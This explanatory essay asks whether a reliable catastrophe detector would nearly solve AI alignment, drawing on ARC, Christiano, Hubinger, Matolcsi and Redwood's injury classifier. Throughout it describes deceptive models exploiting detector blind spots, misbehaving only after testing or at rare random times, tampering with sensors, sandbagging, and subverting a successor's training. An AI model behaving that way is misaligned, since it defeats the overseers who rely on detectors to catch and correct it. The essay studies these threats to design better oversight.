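# Whether a reliable catastrophe detector would already amount to solving AI alignment

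## What a catastrophe detector is and what solving alignment would mean

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from doing great harm. A catastrophe detector is a procedure that judges whether an AI system's output is catastrophic. Nobody yet has one that deserves full trust. Some people argue that having one would nearly solve alignment, because developers could block whatever it flagged or train the system until it stopped producing such outputs. Whether they are right depends a lot on what "catastrophe", "reliable" and "solve" mean, and people in the debate often define these words differently.

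### Catastrophes and the engineering assistant

In 2016 the alignment theorist Paul Christiano used "catastrophe" to mean an event so bad that even one occurrence is too many. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses almost the same definition, behaviour that "must never occur in the real world", but sets a much higher threshold. It classes destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as only undesirable.

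Whoever applies the definition has to choose the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Wherever that threshold is set, a good record elsewhere cannot make up for a catastrophe, so a system that designs a million excellent bridges and one doomsday device has failed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where catastrophic outcomes are possible and the worst case is what matters.

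Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC's 2024 document uses a simple example in which a powerful AI system, M, assists engineers. An engineer gives M a project description, x, and M proposes an action, M(x), which might be a set of drawings, a schedule of works or a recipe for an alloy. The fear is that for some x the proposed action would cause harm on a huge scale. The detector, C, takes M(x) and returns 1 if the action would cause such harm and 0 if not. ARC also calls a project description catastrophic when it leads M to propose a catastrophic action, even if the description looks innocent.

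C is hypothetical, and ARC admits that it does not know how to build a detector with the properties it wants. Its default picture is a weaker but trusted AI system that gets extra time to check M's work. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) also mentions a detector that returns a probability of catastrophe instead of a 0 or 1. Neither version measures how good a proposal is, so a superb bridge design, a mediocre one and a blank sheet of paper all score 0.

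### What the detector has to go on

In the notation above, C receives only the proposed action, which is often not enough to judge whether the action would be catastrophic. For example, "Open the valve and let the tank empty" is harmless if the tank holds water and deadly if it holds chlorine, and the tank's contents may be stated only in the project description. ARC acknowledges this and is willing to give C the description too. It writes C(M(x)) only to keep the notation simple.

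An assistant that works for days, running simulations and ordering parts, produces no single action to judge. Christiano's 2016 version suits this case better because its detector judges a transcript, the whole record of what the system observed and did during one episode of work. The detector should mark a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning the sort that people have a right to expect it to handle. Suppose a saboteur gives the engineering assistant survey data that no real site could have produced, and the assistant designs a dam that would collapse. The detector need not mark that transcript catastrophic, because the observations were implausible.

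One could also judge a plan by carrying it out and seeing whether anybody dies, but outside a simulation this comes too late to prevent anything. A reader of Christiano's proposal also pointed out a logical problem, which is that outcomes depend on the world as well as on the system. If the world may do anything, then for every disaster there is a possible world where it happens whatever the system does, so no system could pass a detector that judges only outcomes. Either somebody has to limit what the world may do, or C has to judge whether the action itself would foreseeably end in disaster.

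### Filters, training signals and errors

Researchers call a trained system a policy when they think of it as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. M's policy is the rule that turns project descriptions into proposed actions. Training changes the rule by adjusting the numbers inside the network. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, each output receives a numerical reward, and the adjustments make highly rewarded kinds of output more frequent.

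A detector can be used in two places. One is after the finished system, where it acts as a filter and blocks bad outputs before they take effect. Daniel Ziegler describes a simple case in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview about an experiment on text generation. The researchers left the text generator unchanged and added a classifier after it. To get a safe output, they drew samples from the generator until the classifier accepted one.

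When the detector is used as a training signal, its verdict serves as a reward, penalty or label that changes the policy itself. Christiano's 2016 scheme gave a catastrophic transcript a reward of −1, while ordinary episodes earned between 0 and 1. ARC describes adjusting the model M to minimize the average value of C(M(x)), where C is the detector.

Using C as a filter and using it in training have very different practical effects. If C only filters outputs, an engineering assistant inclined to propose doomsday devices keeps proposing them, but the engineers never receive the plans. Successful training removes the inclination, or at least the proposals, and C does not have to run once the assistant is deployed. Not having to run C after training matters to ARC, which assumes that C is practical to run during training but takes far too much compute to run on every output afterwards.

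A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Suppose the assistant makes a thousand proposals, of which ten are catastrophic. If C flags nine of the ten, its true positive rate is 90%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 acceptable proposals, its false positive rate is 10%. Neither rate sounds terrible, but 99 of C's 108 alarms, or eleven in twelve, are false.

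A high true positive rate is also useless on its own. A detector that flagged every proposal would catch every catastrophe, but an engineer who obeyed it could never build anything. ARC therefore assumes both that C has a reasonable chance of catching everything people would consider a catastrophe and that it is possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C.

### How reliable is "reliable"?

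On the most generous reading, C is an oracle that is right about every possible output, including outputs that M would never produce and that no human has thought of. Assuming such an oracle for the sake of argument removes the problem of detection, so any problem that remains must have another source.

Developers can most easily measure a detector's accuracy on typical outputs. They collect a large sample of the proposals that the assistant usually makes, have experts label them, and count the detector's mistakes. A detector could get 99.99% of such a sample right and still miss every plan whose harm takes ten years to appear, if the sample contained no such plan. A high score on typical cases therefore doesn't rule out very bad blind spots, which are kinds of bad output that the detector usually misses.

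A detector is harder to make reliable when something is searching for its blind spots. ARC gives the example of image classifiers, which are often vulnerable to pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. With the engineering assistant, a malicious user might look for blind spots by carefully wording the project description. M might also look for them if it is more capable than C and has harmful aims of its own. Training could produce outputs that exploit them without anyone intending it, if it rewards whatever gets past C. Testing a detector on typical outputs gives little evidence of its accuracy on outputs chosen to fool it.

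A much weaker reading requires only that C have some chance of catching each catastrophe. An ARC researcher has suggested that one in a million would be enough. Such a detector would be nearly useless as a filter, since almost every doomsday device would get through. But ARC hopes to estimate from the network's structure how often M would set off C, even when that is too rare to observe, and to train M to lower that estimate. The 2024 document considers even lower odds in a related example, where an AI guards a vault. A thief who tampers expertly with the vault's sensors might get caught one time in a trillion, and ARC thinks that even this could provide some training signal.

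The chance must still be above zero for every catastrophic action, because M could carry out any that it knows C can never recognise and look harmless throughout. So the weaker readings cannot be ranked by their numbers alone. A detector that always misses slow-acting harm can be 99.99% accurate on typical outputs and still fail the weaker-sounding requirement of a one-in-a-million chance of catching any given catastrophe. That requirement applies to every catastrophe, while the accuracy score covers only those in the sample.

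### What would count as solving alignment

At a minimum, solving alignment means that an AI system never does anything catastrophic. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar but narrower goal, which he calls Safety. It means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith does not consider Safety without the benefits of advanced AI a solution. He calls that result "costly non-failure", though he would accept it if necessary.

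A more demanding meaning of solving alignment requires a system to avoid catastrophe while remaining as useful as one built without that restriction. Researchers call the extra time and resources that safety requires the alignment tax. On the strictest reading this tax must be zero, but few people insist on that. Carlsmith asks for safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, by which he means AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and is satisfied with getting into the right range. He does not require that a careful developer be able to keep pace with extremely reckless ones. ARC considers a method that might cost as much as training the model itself, a tax of 100%, and thinks this is small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Usefulness is a matter of degree, unlike avoiding catastrophe, so two people can agree on every fact about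 a system and still disagree about whether it is useful enough.

Other writers use "alignment" to describe the system's motives. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. ARC calls this intent alignment and describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people.

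Christiano's definition of alignment explicitly excludes measures such as locking an AI in a very secure box. By the same reasoning, even a perfect filter cannot make a system aligned in his sense, because it does not change what the system is trying to do, though a training signal might. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on safeguards for early human-level systems, draws a similar distinction. It treats catching and fixing misalignment as a problem that developers could solve even if they could not solve alignment. Christiano's definition is hard to apply. He calls it extremely imprecise and warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he notes, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximise it.

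The engineering assistant could satisfy the first of these meanings without satisfying the other two. Suppose a coastal city asks it for a flood barrier, and it answers this and every other request with a blank page. Leaving aside emergencies in which doing nothing is itself a disaster, it never proposes anything catastrophic. But it is of no use to the city, and it is not trying to give the city what it wants.

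Suppose a brilliant assistant wants to drown the city, and an oracle filters its designs. Because the oracle would block any catastrophic design, the assistant submits a good one, and the city gets a barrier close in quality to what an unrestricted system would have offered. This system is useful and never causes a catastrophe, so someone who cares only about results could call the problem solved for as long as the oracle stays in place. But it is not aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is not trying to do what its operators want.

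An aligned assistant can also cause a catastrophe. While trying to do its best for the city, it might propose a sealant that it wrongly believes is harmless, and the sealant might poison the region's water. Christiano allows that an aligned assistant may fail to recognise that an action has a bad side effect. It is uncertain how often a well-meaning assistant would cause a true catastrophe, because it needs very little skill to refrain from building a doomsday device but may need a great deal to foresee what a new chemical will do to an aquifer in thirty years.

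## The argument that a reliable detector would be enough

The argument that blocking or penalising every catastrophic output would nearly solve alignment is hard to fault when stated loosely, so it helps to spell out its assumptions.

### Five premises

In the filter version, developers block whatever C flags, as in the text-generation experiment that Ziegler described on AXRP. In the reward version, they consult C only during training and penalise whatever it flags. Both versions need the same five premises:

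1. (Accuracy) C's verdicts are right. It flags every catastrophic output and nothing else.
2. (Availability) C delivers a verdict whenever the method calls for one. A filter needs one before each output takes effect, while training needs one for each output that it rewards or penalises.
3. (Feasibility) Some useful policy never triggers C.
4. (Success) Blocking or training actually produces such a policy.
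5. (Sufficiency) A useful policy that never does anything catastrophic is all that alignment asks for.

In the filter version, "policy" means the system and its filter together, since the pair is also a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

The resulting policy, π, produces the output π(x) on input x. Success means that π is useful and that C(π(x)) = 0 for every input x it will ever receive. Accuracy means that an output scoring 0 is not catastrophic. If the premises hold, then π is useful and never does anything catastrophic, so by Sufficiency it is aligned.

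That deduction does not use Availability or Feasibility. They matter because nobody would believe Success without them, since no method can learn from verdicts that never arrive or find a policy that does not exist. The deduction also uses only the half of Accuracy about missed catastrophes. False alarms do not make π dangerous, but enough of them would rule out every useful policy. Assuming that C is an oracle guarantees Accuracy but not Success, which covers every input the policy will meet both during and after training.

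The conclusion is only about results, not motives. The assistant that wants to drown the city satisfies the first four premises when an oracle blocks its worst designs. Anyone who uses "alignment" in Christiano's sense will therefore reject Sufficiency, and no experiment could change their mind, because the disagreement is about a definition.

The premises also don't specify how useful π has to be. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted 2019) offers one standard. He scores a learning method by its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward assuming no such failure. The system should earn about as much reward as the best policy, within some chosen class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. If every high-reward policy in the class is occasionally catastrophic, the system only has to match the best of the lower-reward policies that never are.

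### Who comes close to holding it

Evan Hubinger expects alignment to be hard, but his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) contains one of the clearest statements of the idea that a reliable detector would be enough. He uses Chris Olah's scale of possible difficulty, which runs from "trivial" and "steam engine" up through "Apollo" to "P vs. NP". Hubinger places alignment at the bottom of the scale if solving it only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, and he does not expect developers to fail in that case. He adds that good generalisation, meaning good behaviour in situations that training did not cover, is easy "when you can directly verify what generalization you're getting" and can inspect the model's reasons.

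Hubinger's claim is conditional, and he expects the condition to fail as models get better at hiding misalignment. The condition also requires more than C, because he imagines people who can see why a model behaves as it does, while C evaluates only the behavior. Training away every visible fault could leave a model that behaves well because of an unintended rule of thumb, and C would pass that model until the rule broke down.

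Adrià, a commenter replying under Hubinger's post, is much more confident. Adrià thinks developers can fail many times, learn from each failure and still be fine, as bridge builders do. They have probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and other models that read a system's written reasoning. An aligned model can also help monitor a successor that is only slightly smarter, and the successor can do the same for the next one. Adrià compares this to mathematical induction, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the first step.

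This optimism about detection relies on being able to make mistakes, but a catastrophe is by definition a mistake that must not happen even once. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could do irreparable harm without being able to seize power itself. Developers will very likely use it to help design its successor, and it could align the successor to itself instead of to them. A detector that recognised only doomsday devices would miss every step of that plan. To be accurate in the required sense, C would have to recognise slightly doctored alignment research as the start of a catastrophe.

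The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes close to this position in practice, since so much of its plan assumes a detector. In 2024, ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimating how often M would trigger C than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating, so it had not prioritized building a robust detector. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by ARC researcher Mike Winer, keeps the same outline of estimating the probability of catastrophic failure, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Winer counts sabotage of a newer model's training as a catastrophic failure, so his detector would have to meet Hubinger's objection. But he also lists "something to align to" among the ingredients, meaning a mathematical function that scores how good an output or a state of the world is. A detector that gives every harmless output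 the same score is not that function. Winer calls this ingredient the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

### Verdicts that come too late

Neither Christiano nor ARC relies on the filter version. For ARC, the obstacle is the resources needed to run C. In Christiano's model, it is time, because a system acting in the world cannot wait for a quality-assurance engineer to review each step. These obstacles are smaller during training. Christiano lets the detector judge any sequence of observations and actions, including ones that never happened, so training can begin before the system acts in the real world.

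One reader of his post, avturchin, suggested avoiding the delay by training a second network to predict the detector's verdicts and building it into the system. When there was no time to consult the real detector, the system would choose a plan that the predictor approved, preferring plans that would still pass after small changes. A self-driving car's plan to skid between two pedestrians is fragile, so this test would reject it. The predictor would be faster than the detector but less accurate, because it is a learned copy and makes mistakes of its own.

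In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi (2025) is pessimistic about how much a slow but reliable detector is worth. He worked on ARC's theoretical research and recalls that most of it assumed such a detector. He considers a trusted model T that takes a very long time over each answer and a smarter model U that does the same tasks quickly. The aim is to notice, in about the time U needs, when U gives an answer that T would not have given.

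Matolcsi's hardest example is chess. U is a strong chess program, and T works through every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponentially long. They often choose the same move. Catching U deliberately playing badly without running T would require understanding why the two usually agree, and Matolcsi cannot imagine matching U's neural activity to parts of an exhaustive search. More realistic cases seem nearly as hopeless to him, such as when U answers in a single pass through its network and T reasons at length, perhaps with a search engine. He concludes that researchers with a slow detector would still have to learn to spot anomalies from examples, much as they would without one.

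That conclusion is about catching U in the act. A slow detector could still be useful, because developers could use its verdicts to label a limited number of training examples. But Matolcsi's argument does mean that achieving Availability would take much more than buying enough computers.

### Worlds in which every policy fails

Christiano's feasibility premise is that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript "no matter what nature does". Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, showed that this premise can fail completely, depending on what the detector looks at. At first it looks like the safest premise, because an assistant that answers every request with a blank page seems harmless, and surely some more useful policies are harmless too.

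A problem arises when C evaluates only outcomes and the environment can do anything. Suppose C would flag a week of reports from a flooded city. Some environment produces exactly those reports whatever the system does, so in that environment the excellent flood barrier, the doomsday device and the blank page all get the same verdict. Christiano's training procedure searches for environments where the system fails, so it would never run out of failures to find.

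If developers limited what the environment may do, they would have to decide which storms, saboteurs and equipment faults are possible, with no guarantee against anything they left off the list. The alternative is for C to judge the decision as well as the outcome. Another commenter, rmoehn, objected that Christiano's detector already did this.

Shah knew that, and asked what such a detector would look like in practice. It would presumably have to check whether the system's actions were knowably going to cause something bad. In that case, Shah argued, training would aim at "robust corrigibility" instead of "never letting a catastrophe happen". (A corrigible AI helps people oversee and correct it.) rmoehn saw a good reason to accept the weaker aim, since a system required to prevent every catastrophe would spend its effort trying to foresee disasters and defend against them instead of doing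 its job. They agreed that the detector must determine whether the system can be held accountable for a catastrophe, and that the post should have mentioned this requirement.

Shah's objection does not defeat the argument, but answering it weakens the conclusion. In the earlier example, a well-meaning assistant designs a sealant that poisons a region's water. If nobody could have foreseen the poisoning, a detector that judges decisions should pass the design. Such a detector can at most ensure that a system never makes a catastrophically bad decision, which does not rule out every catastrophe caused by AI. Judging decisions also makes C harder to build, because C has to work out what M could have foreseen, and a very capable M might foresee a great deal that its judges could not.

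### A weaker judge for a stronger system

ARC's default construction for C is the weaker, trusted AI system that checks M's proposals. ARC gives it several advantages over M. It gets more time, so it can go through a flood barrier's design part by part. It can question M about what each part does and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It can run its own experiments to check M's claims and look for side effects. It can also treat any part it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

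ARC describes two ways this could still fail, and simple arithmetic shows how they are related. Suppose that a deceptive M, one with harmful aims that pretends to be benign, slips up in testing and proposes a catastrophic action with probability d. Let q be the chance that the weak judge recognises such an action, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm over a harmless one. When d is small, the judge raises an alarm with probability roughly dq + f for the deceptive M and f for a benign M. Developers can tell the two apart only if dq is large enough compared with f.

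If M is much smarter than its judge, q may be zero for some catastrophic actions, and M could exploit those freely. ARC considers a low but nonzero q less serious, because a deceptive M will still look different from a benign one, even though the estimated risk will be too low. The other failure comes from f, because some harmless actions might fool the judge, just as altered pictures fool image classifiers, and even a benign M might sometimes propose them. If that happens more often than a deceptive M slips up, the judge's alarms cannot distinguish a deceptive M from a benign one.

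Suppose a deceptive M slips up once in a million proposals, and the judge catches one in a million of those slips. Then the rate of correct alarms, dq, is one in a trillion, and a false alarm rate of only one in a billion would produce a thousand false alarms for every correct one. So even a detector that is allowed to miss nearly every slip must almost never raise a false alarm. Caution makes this harder to achieve, because a judge that flags whatever it does not understand will flag much of the work that makes M worth having. The only policies that never trigger it may be those whose work it can follow.

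Christiano asks for nearly the opposite kind of judge. In *Learning with catastrophes*, he writes that a human may be an adequate judge of weak AI systems, but a powerful one could take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. In general he wants a team of humans and AI that is "more competent than the system being trained". The team also needs a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn enough about what an AI did to evaluate it properly. Such a judge would have a high q and a low f. But the AI on the team would have to be trustworthy as well as very capable, so somebody would have to align it first.

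Adrià's chain of models, in which each model checks the next, is a possible way out if the steps stay small. Hubinger doubts they will, because he thinks progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap in intelligence between a model and its successor keeps growing. Another commenter under the post asked what units he was using, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. The commenter proposed measuring how often people prefer a new model's answers to its predecessor's, and had the impression that this gap was not growing. But the chain depends on how often a model could get something catastrophic past its predecessor, and neither measure quite captures this. A successor that wins only slightly more often on ordinary questions might still be much better at getting a catastrophic action past the model checking it.

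### The diamond in the vault

Even a judge with plenty of time may lack the facts they need. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Developers train a network to predict what the vault's cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions keep thieves out, but others tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there after a thief has taken it.

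The pictures look equally good in both cases, so a detector that sees only the pictures has to pass both. But the network may well have the missing information, because it may have to represent the doctoring internally to predict a doctored picture correctly. In the summary quoted on the page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the prediction model "knows" that the camera was tampered with, and the open problem is how to train it to report its information about events off screen.

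The obvious approach, training a reporter on examples that people have labelled, can fail because people can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, the diamond is there exactly when a person would think it is. A network that learned to report what a person would think would therefore score as well as one that learned to report whether the diamond is there, but it would be wrong whenever a thief fooled people. ARC attributes the difficulty to a lack of examples of sophisticated tampering. It looked for training methods that would generalise correctly without them, and concluded that the ones it had described would not always do so.

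This is the basis for the most serious objection to the argument, that assuming C is reliable means assuming a solution to one of the central problems of alignment. When M is more capable than its judges, C can be right about M's proposals only if it has access to what M has worked out but the judges have not. A detector with that access would solve the vault problem, at least for facts that bear on catastrophe.

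Matolcsi reaches the same problem by a different argument in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), which is about estimating how often M would trigger C. A scheming model that waits for a signal before attacking must have some estimate of how likely the signal is. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but Matolcsi does not see how doing so differs from extracting any other belief the model hides.

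Reliability also depends on the system under test. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made this point in 2026 about the assessments that developers carry out before releasing a model. Such an assessment is good evidence only if it would catch misalignment, which requires that the model cannot evade detection and that training has not accidentally made its misbehaviour hard to see. The same applies to C, so a detector that is reliable for one model may be unreliable for a more capable one, or for the same model after more training.

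Hubinger explains why experience so far may make alignment look easier than it is. When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers have ground truth, and they can keep changing the training until the fault disappears. They lose that ground truth with a system smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to notice. In late 2025, he thought that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that developers had therefore faced only the easy version of the problem.

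The charge is right about how much Accuracy assumes, but that does not make the argument invalid. "If we had a reliable detector, alignment would be nearly solved" can be true however hard the detector is to build. Someone who believes it may think that detection is most of alignment, and the vault example supports that view. The charge does rule out using the argument to show that alignment is easy, or that only engineering remains.

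Some of the difficulty also lies in Success, not just Accuracy. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) treats accurate evaluation as one of several sub-problems. The problem he considers most fundamental is "generalization without room for mistakes", which means ensuring that AIs reject catastrophic options when nobody can safely test whether they will. An oracle could identify those options, but it would not make an AI reject them on the first occasion that mattered.

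### Asking less of the detector

The best reply to the charge is that C may need much less than full alignment. ARC asks only for some chance of catching each catastrophe, and argues that rough estimates of the risk would be enough. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will not take them by chance, while a deceptive one will sometimes choose them on purpose and should therefore take them much more often. This argument is convincing for doomsday devices, which nobody builds by accident, but less convincing for the poisonous sealant, where an honest mistake could cause the catastrophe.

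The weak judge has no chance of assessing the remaining actions. For these, ARC hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M selected to look harmless. If a method could do this, the judge would only need to notice that an action looked harmless for an unusual reason, without having to understand the action itself.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the approach with the vault example. Developers start from many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They look for an explanation of how the network's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond in all of them, then test whether the same explanation applies to a new case. Normally the image stays the same from one video frame to the next because light keeps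 reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief built the fake to match. Even a perfect copy would fail the test, because a real diamond keeps its structure when small disturbances leave it unchanged, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that the thief planned so that everything would look the same.

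The same test might expose a deceptive system. ARC imagines a network that predicts videos but whose only goal is to produce paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After release it starts giving deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but ARC hopes that the answers vary because of the network's beliefs about the videos during training and because of its strategy after release. If so, developers could detect the change, shut the system down and retrain it. ARC acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

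Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw the line between usual and unusual reasons in the right place. Suppose the thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the original cases, and the AI defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond stays put, but not for the usual reason, and Matolcsi cannot see how a test would pass this case and still flag camera tampering. He expects false alarms over things as ordinary as an unfamiliar type of drill. Others at ARC agreed that false alarms would occur, but expected them only in stranger situations. The detector might also miss a scheming AI, which behaves well in training because that helps it gain power and later betrays its operators for the same reason.

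ARC's proposed answer to the false alarms, as Matolcsi describes it, is to treat a plan as suspect if carrying out only part of it would lead to contradictory pictures. If a dishonest AI carried out only half of its tampering, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty vault. An honest AI that carried out only half of its defence might let the thief take the diamond, but all the cameras would show that it was gone.

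Matolcsi finds this clever but sees gaps in it. An AI that hired people to do the tampering might escape detection, since doing half of the hiring probably would not produce contradictory pictures. An honest AI could fail the test if the thief also attacked the cameras. With only half of the AI's defence in place, the thief would control some of the cameras but not others, and the pictures would conflict. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution to it.

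So the reply lowers the standard C must meet, but no one has shown how to meet even the lower standard when M is choosing its actions to look harmless. In 2026 Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. He added that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had largely set it aside to work on explaining why models perform well.

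## Using the detector to block bad outputs

In the filter version of the argument, C checks each of M's outputs before it takes effect. If C flags an output, M can generate another, or the developers can substitute something they already consider safe, such as a refusal, a blank page or an answer from a weaker model.

### What a filter does to the outputs

M usually involves some randomness, so one project description can lead to many different proposals. Write p(y | x) for the probability that M produces output y when given x. If M keeps trying until C passes something, the engineer receives y with probability

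q(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z(x) if C(y) = 0

q(y | x) = 0 if C(y) = 1

Z(x) is the total probability, under p, of the outputs that C would pass. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Suppose a city asks for a flood barrier, and M outputs a concrete wall 50% of the time, a steel gate 30% of the time and a design that would drown the city 20% of the time. If C flags only the last of these, Z is 0.8, and the city gets the wall 62.5% of the time and the gate 37.5%. The odds between wall and gate are still five to three. M needs an average of 1/Z attempts to produce an output that passes, which is 1.25 in this example.

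Falling back at the first flag produces the wall 50% of the time, the gate 30% and a blank page 20%. With an oracle, the two procedures are equally safe and resampling is more useful. With an imperfect detector, resampling is riskier because every retry is another chance for C to miss something. Suppose that on some input M proposes only catastrophic designs, and C catches each one independently with probability 99%. With an immediate fallback, a catastrophic design gets through 1% of the time. If M may try up to 100 times, one gets through 63% of the time. A long run of flags is therefore a good reason to stop resampling.

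Installing the filter does not change p. The filter does not use C's verdicts to update M's weights, so nothing pushes M toward outputs that C misses. If C flags 99% of M's catastrophic outputs in testing, developers can expect it to flag about the same share once the filter is running. The filter will still let through the catastrophic outputs that C misses, but M will not produce them more often than before. Developers would not have this assurance if they trained M on C's verdicts.

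The assurance holds only if the queries resemble those in the test, and people who want harmful outputs may ask for them in ways the testers did not try. M also has to stay the same. If developers discard each model that C flags too often until one passes, they are selecting for models that C does not flag, even though they never trained on C's verdicts.

A deceptive M might also behave differently in use than it did in testing. On AXRP, Ziegler described two strategies it could follow and a kind of test suited to each. M could wait for a clear sign that testing was over, which is a reason to test on strange inputs designed to cause failures. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably see nothing but often enough that it would eventually happen over a long deployment. That is a reason to measure very low failure rates on ordinary inputs.

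### A billion queries

Suppose people send M a billion queries and one output in a million is catastrophic, so M produces 1,000 catastrophic outputs. Suppose also that C has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that the system falls back whenever C flags an output. C stops 990 of the catastrophic outputs and lets 10 through. It also blocks about a million acceptable outputs, or roughly a thousand for every catastrophic one it stops. An oracle would block all 1,000 catastrophic outputs and no acceptable ones.

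A hundredfold reduction would be excellent for most kinds of harm, but a catastrophe must not happen even once. If C's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. C would need a true positive rate of about 99.999% to bring the chance of even one miss below 1%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to show C about 300,000 catastrophic outputs of the kind M actually produces, and C would have to catch every one.

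### What an oracle would leave unsolved

Using an oracle as a filter settles the safety half of the Success premise, but the checks still take resources, which is why the Alignment Research Center does not rely on a filter. Ziegler and colleagues raise the same problem with human judges, who might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in deployment. If each check took an expert one minute, a billion outputs would take more than 8,000 working years.

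Developers could run a faster detector on every output and send the oracle only the outputs it flags. If the faster detector were the one from the billion-query example, the oracle would have about a million outputs to check, which would take about eight working years at a minute each. The oracle would clear the false alarms, so users would get their million good outputs back. But it would never see the ten catastrophes that the first detector missed, so developers would want to set that detector to flag far more outputs than they expect to block.

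The Alignment Research Center also worries that filtering might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. Suppose M operates a city's flood gates during a storm surge, and everything it proposes would drown a district. The oracle correctly blocks each proposal, the gates stay where they are, and the district floods anyway. The oracle can identify all of M's proposals as catastrophic, but it cannot supply a better one. Filtering is therefore much better suited to designing a flood barrier, where another week's delay is usually harmless, than to operating one in a storm.

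Harm can also build up over steps that are each acceptable. Suppose M revises the plans for a dam a hundred times and saves a little concrete each time. Any one of these changes would be safe on its own, so a detector that checks each revision in isolation could correctly pass them all. A detector that checks the whole record can flag the revision that takes the dam past its safe limit, even if that revision is no bigger than the others. So the detector has to be right about sequences of outputs and flag a harmful sequence while somebody can still prevent the harm.

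Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a harder case, in which a system steers the world into a situation unlike any it has met before and fails only then. Ziegler answered that steering the world for that purpose would already be unacceptable, and that the oversight procedure should detect and stop it. That answer is reasonable, but it requires C to judge where a step is leading as well as what the step does.

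### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research built a small filter to study how reliable such a filter could be. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which counted as a "catastrophe" if it introduced an injury to a character. The researchers trained a much smaller network to estimate the probability of an injury, starting from 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. The filter rejected any sentence for which this estimate was above about 0.2%.

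The classifier worked well on ordinary text. Of about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first version of the classifier missed two of those. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples, and during resampling it rejected more than half of the story generator's proposals. This barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A story can continue in many ways, so when the classifier wrongly rejected a harmless sentence, the next one was usually about as good.

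The researchers then applied adversarial training to the classifier, searching for injuries it missed and retraining it on them. Contractors wrote such examples by hand, another language model paraphrased them, and in a third round contractors wrote more using a software tool. The training made new failures harder to find. Contractors needed 26 minutes to find each one with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The training brought no measurable gain on ordinary text. The final version also missed two injuries out of 2,447, and an intermediate version missed three, a difference too small to rank them.

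Ziegler soon gave a less favourable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Failures still appeared in random samples. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes constructing a blatantly gruesome example, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Ziegler also wrote that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive.

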